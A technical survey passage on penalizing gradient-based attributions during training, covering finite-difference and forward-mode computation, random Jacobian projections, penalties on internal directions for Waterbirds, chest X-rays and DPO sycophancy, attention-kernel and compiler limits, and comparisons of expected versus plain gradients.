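### Finite differences on parameter gradients

The step size can also affect training when the penalty is on the parameter gradient. Karakida and colleagues penalized its squared length, ‖∇L(θ)‖². They moved the parameters uphill to θ′ = θ + ε∇L(θ) and used (∇L(θ′) − ∇L(θ))/ε in place of the exact derivative. This quotient equals the parameter Hessian, averaged over the segment from θ to θ′, times the gradient at θ. Dauphin and colleagues explain in the same way why sharpness-aware minimization works with ReLU.

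Karakida and colleagues got their highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a fairly large ε, around 0.1, and it was higher than with double backpropagation. This suggests that the finite difference is more than an approximation that takes less compute, since a larger ε would not otherwise be expected to improve the network. A backward difference, which moves the parameters downhill, did worse than the forward one. Very small steps caused numerical errors.

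In a linear model with squared loss, the step size makes no difference, because the Hessian is the same everywhere. To find where the difference comes from, they analysed a model that is linear in its inputs but not in its parameters. Each coefficient is βᵢ = w₊ᵢ² − w₋ᵢ². When many sets of coefficients fit the training data perfectly, the size α of the initial weights determines which one gradient descent reaches. A small α leads to sparse solutions, with few large coefficients, and a large α leads to solutions that spread the weight over many. With a penalty of weight γ, training ends where it would have ended without the penalty from a different initial size:

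α · exp(−γ(c₀ + εc₁ + ε²c₂))

For small γ, this holds up to terms of order γ². Each coefficient has its own α and constants. Since c₀ and c₁ are never negative, the penalty favours sparse solutions even when ε is close to 0. A small forward step strengthens this effect, and a backward step weakens it. In the experiments, c₂ was negative, so the benefit shrank again at larger steps, and training diverged when ε was too large.

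This theorem does not cover input gradients, and nobody seems to have tested whether a large step in input space favours different solutions in the same way. One limiting case is easy to work out, though. If the penalty is the finite difference without the square, and its weight equals the step h, the total loss is

ℓ(x) + h · (ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h = ℓ(x + hd)

This is adversarial training with a single attack step. Karakida and colleagues point out that the corresponding choice for parameter gradients, γ = ε, gives sharpness-aware minimization.

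### Output differences as attributions

The finite-difference step can also be the whole distance to a reference value. Fel and colleagues (2026) include three such penalties in their work on shaping what models rely on. Each penalty moves an internal activation along a concept's direction and squares the resulting change in the output. Noise adds a random amount along the direction, Deletion removes the concept's component, and Shuffle replaces it with the component from another example. All three need an extra forward pass but no input gradient.

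If only one feature changes, the output difference equals that feature's integrated-gradients attribution by completeness, so no sampling along the line is needed. For the single unit relu(wx + b) from the previous section, ordinary backpropagation through f(1) − f(0) gives the true derivatives, 1 for both w and b, whereas double backpropagation at sampled points did not. This is the simplest way to recover the boundary terms of a path attribution, but each extra forward pass handles only one feature, or one group of features that move together. Shuffle still squares a difference from one random reference, so the variance from the choice of reference remains in the penalty.

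These differences are not divided by the step, as a measured slope would be, so λ has to match the size of the change. Fel and colleagues show that, for a linear output, Noise equals the squared slope times the noise variance, and Shuffle equals the squared slope times twice the concept's variance in the data.

### Forward-mode derivatives

Forward-mode differentiation gives the exact slope in one chosen direction v without a backward pass to the input. Each layer computes its values as usual, along with the rates at which they change as the input moves along v:

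ȧ₀ = v,  ḣⱼ = Wⱼȧⱼ₋₁,  ȧⱼ = g′(hⱼ) ⊙ ḣⱼ

These are the equations of the backward-backward pass in double backpropagation, with v in place of the penalty's derivative. The rates at the last layer are the slopes of the logits along v, so a penalty on them is an ordinary function of the forward pass. One backward pass then trains it. PyTorch computes the logits and their slopes in one line:

```python
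logits, slopes = torch.func.jvp(model, (x,), (v.expand_as(x),))
```

In the small network with v = (0, 1), ḣ is 2, the gate is open and the slope is 2. The gradient of the squared slope is 4 with respect to w₂ and 0 with respect to b. Double backpropagation gives the same gradients, so forward mode also omits the boundary term in a ReLU network.

Fel and colleagues offer forward mode as an alternative for their gradient penalty and note that it avoids the second backward pass. It saves little arithmetic, though, because computing the forward-mode derivatives doubles the work of both the forward and backward passes. For 50 layers, this comes to 198 large operations, one fewer than with double backpropagation.

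Forward mode saves computation when a penalty covers many outputs. One backward pass gives the slopes of one output with respect to every feature, while one forward-mode pass gives the slopes of every output along one direction. If a model with 1,000 classes should ignore a single column of a table, the penalty should include all 1,000 slopes, because a penalty on a single logit is easy to evade. This takes about 100,000 operations with backward passes and 198 with forward mode.

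Double backpropagation takes fewer operations when every feature needs its own value. Each further direction adds 99 operations for 50 layers, so the 784 pixels of an MNIST image would take 77,715, against 199 for double backpropagation on one loss. In *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks*, Martnishn and Anderson (2026) carry the derivatives for all input features through the forward pass and penalize their squares at every layer. By their formulas, this takes d times the work of a forward pass, where d is the number of input features, while double backpropagation takes about 3 times. They nevertheless present their method as needing much less computation than double backpropagation.

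Their experiments do not show which penalty works better either. In the smallest ReLU networks, their penalty lowered the mean input gradient on MNIST from 0.169 to 0.122, while an ordinary input-gradient penalty left it almost unchanged at 0.170. The ordinary penalty was probably too weak to have an effect, so the test provides little evidence about the method.

### Random projections

If a penalty depends only on the sum of squared slopes, random directions can replace separate passes for each feature. Each entry of the direction v is +1 or −1 at random. In the small network the slopes are 1 and 2, so the slope along v has size 3 or 1 with equal probability. The squares, 9 and 1, average to 5, which is the sum of squared slopes, 1² + 2². For a masked penalty, the entries of v are zero for features it doesn't cover. This method doesn't work for penalties that depend on each attribution separately,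 such as a penalty on the absolute differences between the attributions of neighbouring pixels.

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, estimate the size of the Jacobian this way, with one forward-mode pass per random input direction. They also give a version that uses random output vectors and backward passes. They wanted to speed up grokking, in which a network fits its training data long before it does well on test data.

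Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, worked out how accurate the version with random output vectors is. With C classes and a random vector v of length 1, the estimate of ‖J‖² is

C · ‖Jᵀv‖²

Training on it still takes double backpropagation. Unlike the square of a noisy attribution, this estimate is unbiased, because the average of the squares is the intended quantity. Its variance is

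(2C · Tr(JJᵀJJᵀ) − 2‖J‖⁴) / (C + 2)

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the logit gradients all have the same length and are perpendicular to each other, the variance is zero and a single projection is exact. The worst case is a Jacobian whose rows all point along the same line. The variance is then 2(C − 1)/(C + 2) times the squared mean, which for 10 classes is a standard deviation of 122%. Averaging over a batch of 100 similar images reduces this to about 12%.

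The worst case may be common. Walker and colleagues prove that, when training data are sparse and the size of the Jacobian is limited, the classifier with the lowest loss has this kind of Jacobian at every training example.

Even so, with batches of 100 on MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy or Jacobian size between one projection, three projections and the exact penalty. Varga and colleagues had also seen no loss of accuracy from a random projection in 2017. In Hoffman and colleagues' experiments, the penalty reduced the size of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1 on MNIST, with test accuracy at about 99% either way. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the size from 115 to 4.0, and accuracy dropped from 76.8% to 75.4%.

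In Hoffman and colleagues' tests, training with the penalty took about 1.3 times as long as without it on MNIST, and at most about twice as long in the other tests. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* cites their work when it says that explicit Jacobian penalties require a lot of computation, which seems inconsistent with these timings. Hoffman and colleagues' formula for several projections omits the factor C, so their printed algorithm is the version to implement. On ImageNet, the omission would make the penalty 1,000 times weaker.

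Multiplying Jᵀv by a mask before squaring it turns the method into an attribution penalty on the slopes of all the logits with respect to the marked features. Hoffman and colleagues penalized every feature equally and tested robustness to noise and attacks, so their results support the accuracy of the estimate but do not show whether a masked version would stop a model from relying on a particular feature.

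## Penalizing attributions to internal features of large models

A pixel mask cannot mark every unwanted feature. The gray square in Decoy MNIST is in a corner, but the background of a bird photograph covers different pixels in every image, and a language model's tendency to agree with its user has no fixed position in the text. Fel and colleagues penalize such features inside the network, where a single direction in the activations often represents each one.

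They split the model at a chosen layer. The lower part, called the encoder, turns the input into a vector of activations z. The upper part, the readout, turns z into a number s(z), such as a logit. The unwanted concept has a direction v, a vector of length 1 along which z moves when the concept changes. The penalty is

ω = E[ ν(z, v)² ]

where ν is any attribution of the output to the concept. The simplest is the slope of the output along v, ν = ∇s(z) · v.

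### What the split saves

Computing attributions to an internal layer requires backpropagating only from the output to that layer. If m of the network's L linear layers are in the readout, the part after the chosen layer, then the first backward pass and the backward-backward pass take m operations each instead of L. The forward-backward pass merges with the task loss's backward pass, so a training step takes 2L − 1 + 2m operations. For a 50-layer network with a penalty 10 layers below the output, a step takes 119 operations, compared with 99 for ordinary training and 199 for a penalty at the input. The extra memory shrinks in the same way, because the program stores only the readout's backward pass.

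Penalizing attributions to internal features saves more computation when the encoder is frozen. On the skin images, where only the last three layers were trained, a pixel-gradient penalty took 50 operations per step, whereas a penalty on attributions to the stored activations entering those layers would take 11.

For a two-class model, the code is nearly the same as for an input gradient:

```python
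z = encoder(x)
logits = readout(z)
score = (logits[:, 1] - logits[:, 0]).sum()
(g,) = torch.autograd.grad(score, z, create_graph=True)
penalty = (g @ v).pow(2).mean()
(F.cross_entropy(logits, y) + lam * penalty).backward()
```

If the encoder is frozen, `z` also needs `requires_grad_(True)`. Penalizing several directions instead of one adds almost no compute, because each slope is a dot product with the same gradient `g`. For a single direction, forward-mode differentiation can also compute the slope.

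### Which layers the penalty trains

Unlike pixels, which stay fixed during training, z changes whenever the encoder does, so the penalty's derivative with respect to z also matters. When the penalized attribution is the slope, that derivative involves the readout's Hessian with respect to its input.

Let the readout be the earlier small network, s = relu(z₁ + 2z₂), with z = (1, −0.4) and v = (0, 1). The slope along v is 2 and the penalty is 4. Small changes to z keep the ReLU active and the slope at 2, so the penalty gives the encoder no gradient. Fel and colleagues derive the same result for ReLU readouts of any depth. With GELU instead of ReLU, the penalty's gradient with respect to z is (4.03, 8.06), so the encoder learns to move its activations to where the GELU is less steep.

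Gradient × input, applied to an internal activation z, multiplies the slope by z · v, the activation's component along v. In this example, the attribution is 2 × (−0.4) = −0.8. The derivative of the squared attribution with respect to z₂ is −3.2 even with ReLU, so gradient descent also trains the encoder to move z₂ toward zero. Detaching z · v, so that PyTorch treats it as a constant, removes this effect.

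### Seven attributions to a direction

Fel and colleagues compare seven attributions. In the table, z₀ is z without its component along v, and the last column gives the penalty for a linear readout s = w · z + b.

| Attribution | Definition | Second backward pass | Penalty for a linear readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∇s(z) · v | yes | (w · v)² |
| SmoothGrad | average of ∇s(z + noise) · v | yes, at several points | (w · v)² |
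| Gradient × input | (z · v)(∇s(z) · v) | yes | E[(z · v)²] (w · v)² |
| Integrated gradients | (z · v) times the average slope from z₀ to z | yes, at several points | E[(z · v)²] (w · v)² |
| Deletion | s(z) − s(z₀) | no | E[(z · v)²] (w · v)² |
| Noise | s(z + ξv) − s(z), with random ξ | no | Var(ξ) (w · v)² |
| Shuffle | change in s when another example supplies z · v | no | 2 Var(z · v) (w · v)² |

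For a linear readout on fixed activations, each penalty is a positive constant times (w · v)², so it is zero exactly when the readout ignores the concept. If some solution with the lowest possible task loss also ignores the concept, no other solution can have a lower total loss, so all seven penalties favour the same solutions, whatever the value of λ. The proof does not cover nonlinear readouts or encoders that are still training.

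As with a single input feature, the change in output from deleting one internal feature equals its integrated-gradients attribution, even when the readout is nonlinear, so computing the attribution does not require sampling points along the integration path.

### Finding the direction

For a penalty, v should be the direction in which z moves when the concept changes. Fel and colleagues estimate this direction with the difference of means, which is the average of z with the concept minus the average without it. Training a linear probe, a classifier that detects the concept from z, is the more obvious method, but it gives the direction in which the concept is easiest to detect. That direction is tilted away from those in which the activations also vary for other reasons.

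A penalty along the wrong direction can miss a readout's dependence on a concept. Suppose the concept moves z along (1, 0), but a probe returns (0.8, −0.6). A readout with weights (0.6, 0.8) has zero slope along the probe's direction, so its penalty is zero, but its slope along the concept's direction is 0.6.

Their bird experiments show the same problem. With a frozen encoder and the same λ, worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the penalty used the difference of means and about 80% with a logistic probe. With the direction of a least-squares probe it was only 61% to 63%. (Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the combinations of class and concept, here two kinds of bird on two kinds of background.)

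### Bird photographs

The bird images came from a version of Waterbirds, a dataset of photographed birds placed on new backgrounds. All 2,066 training images showed landbirds on land or waterbirds on water, so a network could predict the labels from either the bird or the background. The test set had 256 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. The encoder was DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer.

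Fel and colleagues computed the background direction from 64 other birds, again shown on both backgrounds, without using class labels. When the encoder was also training, they recomputed the direction every 100 steps, because the encoder could otherwise come to represent the background in a direction the penalty did not cover.

| Penalty location and training | Worst-group accuracy with a penalty |
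|---|---|
| Last layer, frozen encoder, linear readout | above 95% |
| Last layer, frozen encoder, nonlinear readout | above 94% |
| Last layer, whole model training | 93% to 97.7% |
| Block 9, whole model training | 85.9% to 93.8% |

Ordinary training of the whole model reached 51.6%. All the figures are averages over three runs.

This is strong evidence that a penalty on one direction can settle a choice that the training labels leave open. The information needed to settle it came from the paired images, which are easy to make when a background can be swapped but harder to obtain for most other concepts. With a frozen encoder, removing the direction from the activations did about as well without needing a second derivative. At block 9, however, the penalties did better.

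### Chest X-rays

The second test was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, which is visible in the image, so a network can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Fel and colleagues made the drain a perfect predictor of the disease in training by using 576 images that showed both and 576 that showed neither. They trained a linear readout on a frozen medical image encoder.

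Besides using a direction from labelled drains, Fel and colleagues tried to find the shortcut automatically. A sparse autoencoder, a network that describes activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, supplied 120 candidates. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored how likely each feature was to be a shortcut, based on where it was active. They used the highest-scoring features to sort images into groups with and without the shortcut, then used the differences between these groups to build a set of up to eight directions to penalize.

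Ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training on balanced data reached 56.0%. Penalties based on labelled drains closed most of this gap, and some penalties based on the language model's scores matched or exceeded the balanced result.

Fel and colleagues describe this as reaching the ceiling, but the ceiling is low, since random guessing has an expected accuracy of 50% in every group. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 percentage points, and small differences from the balanced result mean little. The automatic method also depended indirectly on drain labels, because the images used to find the directions had been balanced using those labels, and the researchers chose the settings by worst-group accuracy on a labelled validation set.

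### Sycophancy in preference training

The largest experiments concern direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of replies to favour the chosen reply over the rejected one. Fel and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that DPO makes the OLMo 3 model more sycophantic. They measured sycophancy by asking the model multiple-choice questions, telling it its answers were wrong, and counting how often it changed them.

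A language model judge labelled fewer than 1% of the training pairs as sycophantic, and removing 30,000 pairs barely reduced the sycophancy. The likely cause is how the pairs were made. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen replies and a much less sycophantic 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones, so training on the difference could pass on the larger model's sycophancy even when the replies didn't look sycophantic.

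The penalty uses the preference margin, which measures how strongly the model favours the chosen reply, instead of the logit. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers applied the penalty after block 17 of 32, on the first 1,024 tokens of both replies. They computed the direction from 4,706 conversations in which the model had either given in to a challenge or kept its correct answer, and recomputed it every 10 steps.

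With gradient × input, sycophancy stayed near its level before DPO, and the model kept DPO's gains on six benchmarks. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with λ between 0.1 and 1. This is the best evidence so far that attribution penalties are usable on large language models, though it covers only one behaviour and one model family.

The noise and shuffle penalties failed, although they need no second derivative. Fel and colleagues suspect that these methods need a visible sign of the behaviour in the data. Another possible reason is that gradient × input trains the encoder directly through z · v. When Fel and colleagues copied single blocks from the penalized 7-billion-parameter model into the ordinary DPO model, blocks above the penalty layer did not reduce sycophancy. Copying five blocks just below that layer gave about three quarters of the full reduction.

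By the operation counts, the two extra passes through the upper 15 blocks add about as much work as one forward pass through the whole model. Updating the direction may add the same amount, since it runs all 4,706 conversations through the lower 17 blocks every 10 steps. Over an epoch of 975 steps and about 250,000 replies, this comes to about one full forward pass per reply, if the conversations are as long as the replies.

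### Second derivatives in attention kernels

Some of the software that makes large models fast does not support second derivatives. Attention compares every token with every other, which gives an N × N matrix of weights for N tokens. FlashAttention, the standard fast implementation, computes this matrix in small tiles in the processor's on-chip memory, never stores it whole, and recomputes the tiles in the backward pass.

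Givans, Crawshaw and Liu (2026) note in *FlashBoB* that FlashAttention does not support a second backward pass. In the PyTorch forum thread *RuntimeError*, a user tried to compute second derivatives of a GPT model and got an error saying that the derivative of the flash attention backward step "is not implemented".

The usual remedy is plain attention, which PyTorch selects with `sdpa_kernel(SDPBackend.MATH)`. It supports second derivatives but stores the N × N matrices. Givans and colleagues tested one attention layer of GPT-2 Small, with 12 heads and a batch of 4, on an 80 GB A100. Plain attention ran out of memory at 8,192 tokens, where a single matrix for all heads and examples takes 12.9 GB in 32-bit numbers and the second backward pass needs several. At 1,024 tokens, the length used for the sycophancy penalty, each matrix takes 0.2 GB.

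FlashBoB computes the exact second backward pass in tiles. This is difficult mainly because the derivative of softmax depends on sums over whole rows of the matrix. Givans and colleagues show that two extra numbers per row are enough. One pass over the rows computes these numbers along with half of the results, and a second pass over the columns computes the rest.

On the same GPU it handled 262,144 tokens and was up to 10 times faster than plain PyTorch. When training a language model on a billion tokens with Sophia-H, an optimizer that uses second derivatives of the loss, it reduced time and memory by a factor of 2.2. Against a baseline that differed only in the attention kernel, the gain was a factor of 1.22 to 1.70. Givans and colleagues did not test attribution penalties, but these need the same operation.

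### Compiled and sharded training

`torch.compile` speeds up a model by translating it into optimized code. PyTorch's *torch.compile has different autograd semantics* (2025) explains that the compiler traces the backward pass when it compiles the forward pass. The traced backward pass is not differentiable, so double backpropagation through the compiled model produces an error.

Double backpropagation still fails if the forward pass is compiled, even when the penalty is excluded from compilation. According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *Torch.compile emits double backward error even when the corresponding function is disabled*, a compiled forward pass cannot have an ordinary backward pass. Developers had tried to add support for second derivatives but dropped the work because it was hard and not a priority. In June 2026, PyTorch's documentation still described tracing the backward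 pass in advance.

Penalizing attributions to internal features reduces both problems. Only the readout needs a second backward pass, so the encoder can keep FlashAttention and compiled code while the readout runs in ordinary PyTorch with plain attention. Penalizing attributions to the input would require the slower versions throughout the model.

Models too large for one GPU are often trained with fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP), which splits the parameters across GPUs and gathers each layer's parameters when they are needed. PyTorch's *FullyShardedDataParallel* (2022), updated in May 2026, lists double backward as unsupported because of how FSDP attaches its own steps to the backward pass.

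The newer version, described in PyTorch's *torch.distributed.fsdp.fully_shard* (2024), gathers a layer's parameters before its backward pass and frees them afterwards. Double backpropagation uses those parameters again, so it works only if the software gathers them a second time. Before a long run, it is sensible to compare the penalty's gradients with and without sharding on a small model.

Where double backpropagation fails, a finite difference along v can replace it. For gradient × input, the attribution becomes

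(z · v) · ( s(z + hv) − s(z) ) / h

with a small step h. This works with FlashAttention and compiled code. Under the older FSDP, the readout must be its own sharded unit, because FSDP cannot run part of a unit separately.

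## How the choice of penalized attribution changes the trained model

Softplus, single samples and finite differences each change what a penalty constrains, but these changes may not matter in the trained model. A direct way to test this is to train the same model twice with the same penalty function, applied to a different attribution each time. Erion and colleagues ran this test on three tasks, penalizing expected gradients in one network and plain input gradients in the other.

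### Smooth attributions and noisy images

They trained a VGG-16 network from scratch on CIFAR-10, penalizing the total variation of the attributions, which measures the differences between neighbouring pixels' attributions. Each attribution came from one random sample. They tried 20 values of λ, each ten times the last, and kept the one that gave the smoothest attributions with accuracy within 10% of the unpenalized network's. Then they added random noise to the test images.

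The penalty on expected gradients lowered accuracy on clean images from 0.93 to 0.85. But at high noise levels, it made the network more than twice as accurate as the unpenalized one, while the penalty on plain gradients did not. With an accuracy limit of 1% instead of 10%, λ dropped from 0.001 to 0.0001, clean accuracy was 0.925, and the two penalties gave similar, small gains against noise. Erion and colleagues again describe the two penalties as performing similarly well on MNIST with the 1% limit.

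On images, expected gradients had a clear advantage only if the user accepts an eight-point loss in accuracy. That comparison uses a single λ, because the next higher value destroyed the accuracy of both networks. A plain-gradient penalty with λ = 0.003 might have given a different tradeoff between accuracy and robustness.

The advantage may also come much more from where the gradients are penalized than from better attributions. A single-sample penalty uses gradients at random blends of two photographs, while the plain penalty uses gradients at the training images. Noisy test images also lie away from the training images, so constraining the network between training examples could by itself help it cope with noise. Penalizing the total variation of plain gradients at the same blended images would test this, but Erion and colleagues did not include that comparison.

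The two penalties also favour different networks. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values 0.9 and 0.1, and a linear model gives each a weight of 1. The plain gradients are equal, so their total variation is zero. With a black reference, the path attributions are 0.9 and 0.1, which differ by 0.8. The model would need weights of 1 and 9 to make these attributions equal. It isn't obvious whether a good image classifier should have smooth gradients, which the first penalty encourages, or smooth contributions, which the second encourages.

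Erion and colleagues also fine-tuned a VGG-16 on ImageNet with the penalty on expected gradients. Accuracy fell from 70.9% to 69.9% after one epoch, and to 67.4% after another quarter of an epoch with λ doubled. Attribution maps drawn with expected gradients, integrated gradients and plain gradients all looked clearer, which suggests that the penalty changed more than the one attribution it acted on. However, clarity was judged by eye on a few images, and there was no network trained with the penalty on plain gradients for comparison.

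### Drug response in leukemia

The second task was to use the activity of a leukemia patient's genes to predict how well a drug kills the patient's tumour cells. The data covered 218 patients and 145 drugs. Erion and colleagues first trained a network with two hidden layers, then trained it for five more epochs, alternating between the task loss and a penalty on differences between the attributions of related genes. They drew 10 references per attribution.

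The penalty on expected gradients improved predictions significantly (p = 0.002 over ten retrainings), but the same penalty on plain gradients did not. Two controls make the improvement more convincing. Five extra epochs without a penalty brought no gain, and neither did a penalty based on a random graph with as many links between genes as the real one.

All ten retrainings used the same split of the patients, with about 44 in the test set. The p-value therefore reflects the randomness of training and provides little evidence about whether the gain would hold for other patients.

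It is also not obvious why the plain gradient does worse here. Erion and colleagues scaled each gene's activity to mean 0 and variance 1. In a linear model, a gene's average absolute expected gradient is its absolute weight times its average distance from the mean, which is about 0.8 for a normal distribution. If all genes had distributions of the same shape, the two penalties in such a model would differ only by a constant factor. The difference in results must come from the network's nonlinearity, from genes with unusual distributions, or from how well the penalty's strength suited each attribution.

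### Survival from 100 patients

For their third task, Erion and colleagues trained models to predict ten-year survival, a task Hesse and colleagues later repeated. Erion and colleagues used 200 random selections of 100 training patients, with all 100 patients in each selection serving as references. The sparsity penalty rewards a high Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all features have the same average attribution and close to 1 when one feature has all the attribution.

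This experiment is the most informative of the three because it varied the penalty function as well as the attribution. The table gives the t statistic for the advantage in AUC of the Gini penalty on expected gradients over each alternative. It measures how large the average advantage is relative to its uncertainty. (An L1 penalty is a sum of absolute values.)

| Alternative | t statistic |
|---|---|
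| L1 penalty on all weights | 4.3 |
| L1 penalty on expected gradients | 11.5 |
| Gini penalty on plain gradients | 15.1 |
| L1 penalty on plain gradients | 18.3 |
| No penalty | 22.2 |

Expected gradients clearly beat plain gradients when both were trained with the Gini penalty. The choice of penalty function also mattered, since the Gini penalty on expected gradients clearly beat an L1 penalty on them. The closest competitor was an L1 penalty on the weights, which needs neither attributions nor double backpropagation.

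Part of the advantage over plain gradients may come from the way expected gradients weight rare features. The survey's 35 variables became 118 features, mostly yes-or-no columns, all scaled to the same variance. In a linear model, the plain gradient doesn't depend on how rare a feature is. The expected gradient scales with the feature's average distance from its mean, which is only about 0.2 for an answer that 1% of people give. The rare answer therefore gets a small attribution, and a Gini penalty on expected gradients tends to remove it. Removing it is sensible because it appears only about once among 100 training patients.

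If this is the reason, multiplying each plain gradient by its feature's average distance from the mean could give much of the benefit without extra compute. Nobody seems to have tried this. Hesse and colleagues' result on the same survey fits the explanation, since their input times gradient also includes the feature's distance from its mean.

In Erion and colleagues' experiments, the evidence for using one sample per attribution (k = 1) comes from the image experiments, where the benefit over plain gradients disappeared under the stricter accuracy limit. Neither the leukemia result nor the survival result used k = 1.

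### Meeting a penalty by rescaling

A network can lower many penalties without changing which features it uses. For example, total variation halves if every attribution halves. Dividing all of a classifier's logits by two halves the logit gradients and leaves the predicted class the same. Once the model fits well, this raises the task loss only slightly. In a two-class model where the correct class's logit is 10 higher than the other, halving the gap raises the cross-entropy from 0.00005 to 0.007.

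Erion and colleagues therefore divided each image's attributions by their standard deviation before computing the total variation. For two pixels with attributions 3 and 1, the total variation is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalized value is 2. Halving both attributions reduces the total variation to 1 and the standard deviation to 0.5, so the normalized value is still 2.

In a ReLU network with fixed gates, scaling down a weight matrix always reduces a squared logit-gradient penalty, so gradient descent on the penalty acts partly by shrinking the weights. With a normalized penalty, the products of the matrix entries and the penalty's derivatives with respect to them sum to zero, so scaling the whole matrix does not reduce the penalty.

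The Gini coefficient doesn't depend on scale either. The gene penalty does, so some of its nearly 100-fold drop during fine-tuning could come from smaller attributions overall. The random graph controls for this because a network can also reduce that penalty by shrinking its attributions. The random graph did not improve predictions, so shrinkage alone is unlikely to explain the gain from the real graph.

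Shrinkage also occurs in trained networks. In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a hard version of Decoy MNIST, in which each image has a digit in one half, chosen at random, and a decoy that reveals the label in the other. They compared an unnormalized gradient penalty with a method that trains the network to withstand any change to the decoy within a set range. In the typical image, the gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 with the penalty and 6.7 with the other method. But the ratio of the decoy gradient to the digit gradient was 0.26 with the penalty and 0.05 with the other method. The penalty had made the network less sensitive to the digit as well as to the decoy.

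Attribution maps can be normalized in several ways. Some of the losses in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) divide the map by its largest absolute value. Another maximizes the share of positive attribution that falls inside a box around the object. This loss does not require attribution to be uniform within the box, so attribution can concentrate on the object even though the box includes some background.

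Training can lower a forbidden feature's share of the total attribution by reducing the model's slope on that feature or by increasing its slope on others. If a model has a slope of 1 on an allowed feature and 2 on a forbidden one, the forbidden feature's share is two thirds. Raising the allowed slope to 8 lowers that share to a fifth, but the output still changes just as much with the forbidden feature. Users who want to remove the feature's influence therefore need to check its unnormalized slope too.

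Path attributions are harder to shrink than plain gradients because they must add up to the difference between the output and the reference output. The task loss keeps the logits of different classes apart, which limits how far all the attributions can shrink together. Plain gradients have no such limit, since a network can be flat at every training input and still change steeply between them.

### Two comparisons that do not favour path attributions

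Heo and colleagues used the same decoy images to compare a penalty on plain gradients with one on integrated gradients, and got the opposite result from Erion and colleagues. They also combined each penalty with adversarial training in which the attack could change only the decoy.

| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on the worst digit |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| Integrated-gradients penalty | 26.7% | 17.6% |
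| Plain-gradient penalty | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Adversarial training on the decoy | 67.6% | 51.4% |
| Adversarial training and integrated-gradients penalty | 80.5% | 62.1% |
| Adversarial training and plain-gradient penalty | 96.9% | 95.8% |

The gap between the two attributions is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. Heo and colleagues tuned the plain-gradient penalty carefully, including its weight decay, but their short appendix on integrated gradients gives no reference input, number of steps or tuning procedure. The result shows little except that a more principled attribution does not guarantee a better model.

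They tuned weight decay because a zero gradient at the training inputs does not constrain the function elsewhere. In a two-dimensional example, they penalized the function's gradient along the vertical axis. Without weight decay, the decision boundary ran vertically past every training point but curved in between, so moving a point up or down could still change its class. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

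They also bound how far the output of a two-layer ReLU network can move when the forbidden features change, assuming the slopes for those features are zero at every training input. The bound is proportional to how far the features move times the sum of the squared weights. The size of the weights already limits the slope this much, so the same bound holds without the penalty. Adversarial training covers the region around each input, which is probably why it works so well together with a gradient penalty.

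In *VisFIS*, Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) found almost no difference between the two kinds of attribution. Their models answered questions about images, and people had marked which objects mattered for the answer. VisFIS adds four terms to the loss. One penalizes attributions on unimportant objects, and another rewards attributions that agree with the human marks. The other two train the model on altered images that contain only the important objects or only the unimportant ones.

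With all four terms, validation accuracy was 72.55% for plain gradients and 72.43% for expected gradients. With only the agreement term, it was 71.03% and 71.80%, respectively. More samples did not help, as accuracy was 71.80% with 2 extra passes, 71.75% with 15, and 71.54% with 30.

Two details limit what this comparison can show. In the test of different sample numbers, every feature had the same reference value of −1, so the attribution was really integrated gradients at random points on a single path. In the test with all four terms, the plain gradients were computed for the correct answer, while the expected gradients were computed for the predicted one.

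In a control experiment, Ying and colleagues replaced the human marks with random ones for one term at a time and measured accuracy on questions whose typical answers differed from those in training. Random marks in the agreement term lowered accuracy from 43.8% to 39.6%. With random marks in the penalty on unimportant objects, accuracy was 44.2%. Within the full method, this penalty worked just as well with random marks as with human ones, so whatever it contributed was general regularization. A comparison of two attributions can't rule out this explanation unless it also tests random marks.

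### Better explanations without better behaviour

The penalized attribution can also improve while the model keeps relying on the wrong feature. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, measured both the attribution and this reliance. They pasted items of clothing from Fashion-MNIST onto CIFAR-10 photographs and trained a classifier to identify the item. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image. It matched the item in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images and was random in the main test.

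They trained a ResNet18 from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer (ViT) with the four VisFIS terms, separately and together. The attribution terms used the plain gradient of the correct class's logit, converted to absolute values and normalized. The other terms used the same object masks to change the data. The most successful of these added copies of the training images with everything except the object removed.

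The attribution terms raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the object alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average. These figures are somewhat optimistic for every method, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose each λ by its accuracy on the test with random shortcuts.

Object-only images helped most clearly when a mask could separate the shortcut from the object, as with the coloured square and backgrounds that strongly predicted the item. They helped less with the tint, which also covers the object. The attribution terms were more competitive for the tint, but their gains were still small.

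They then tested whether the new explanations described the new models accurately. The test replaces pixels with a neutral value, first from highest attribution to lowest, then in the reverse order. If the explanation is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first case and late in the second. Faithfulness rose in some ResNet18 settings with the attribution terms, mainly for gradient-based explanations, and often fell after training on the object alone.

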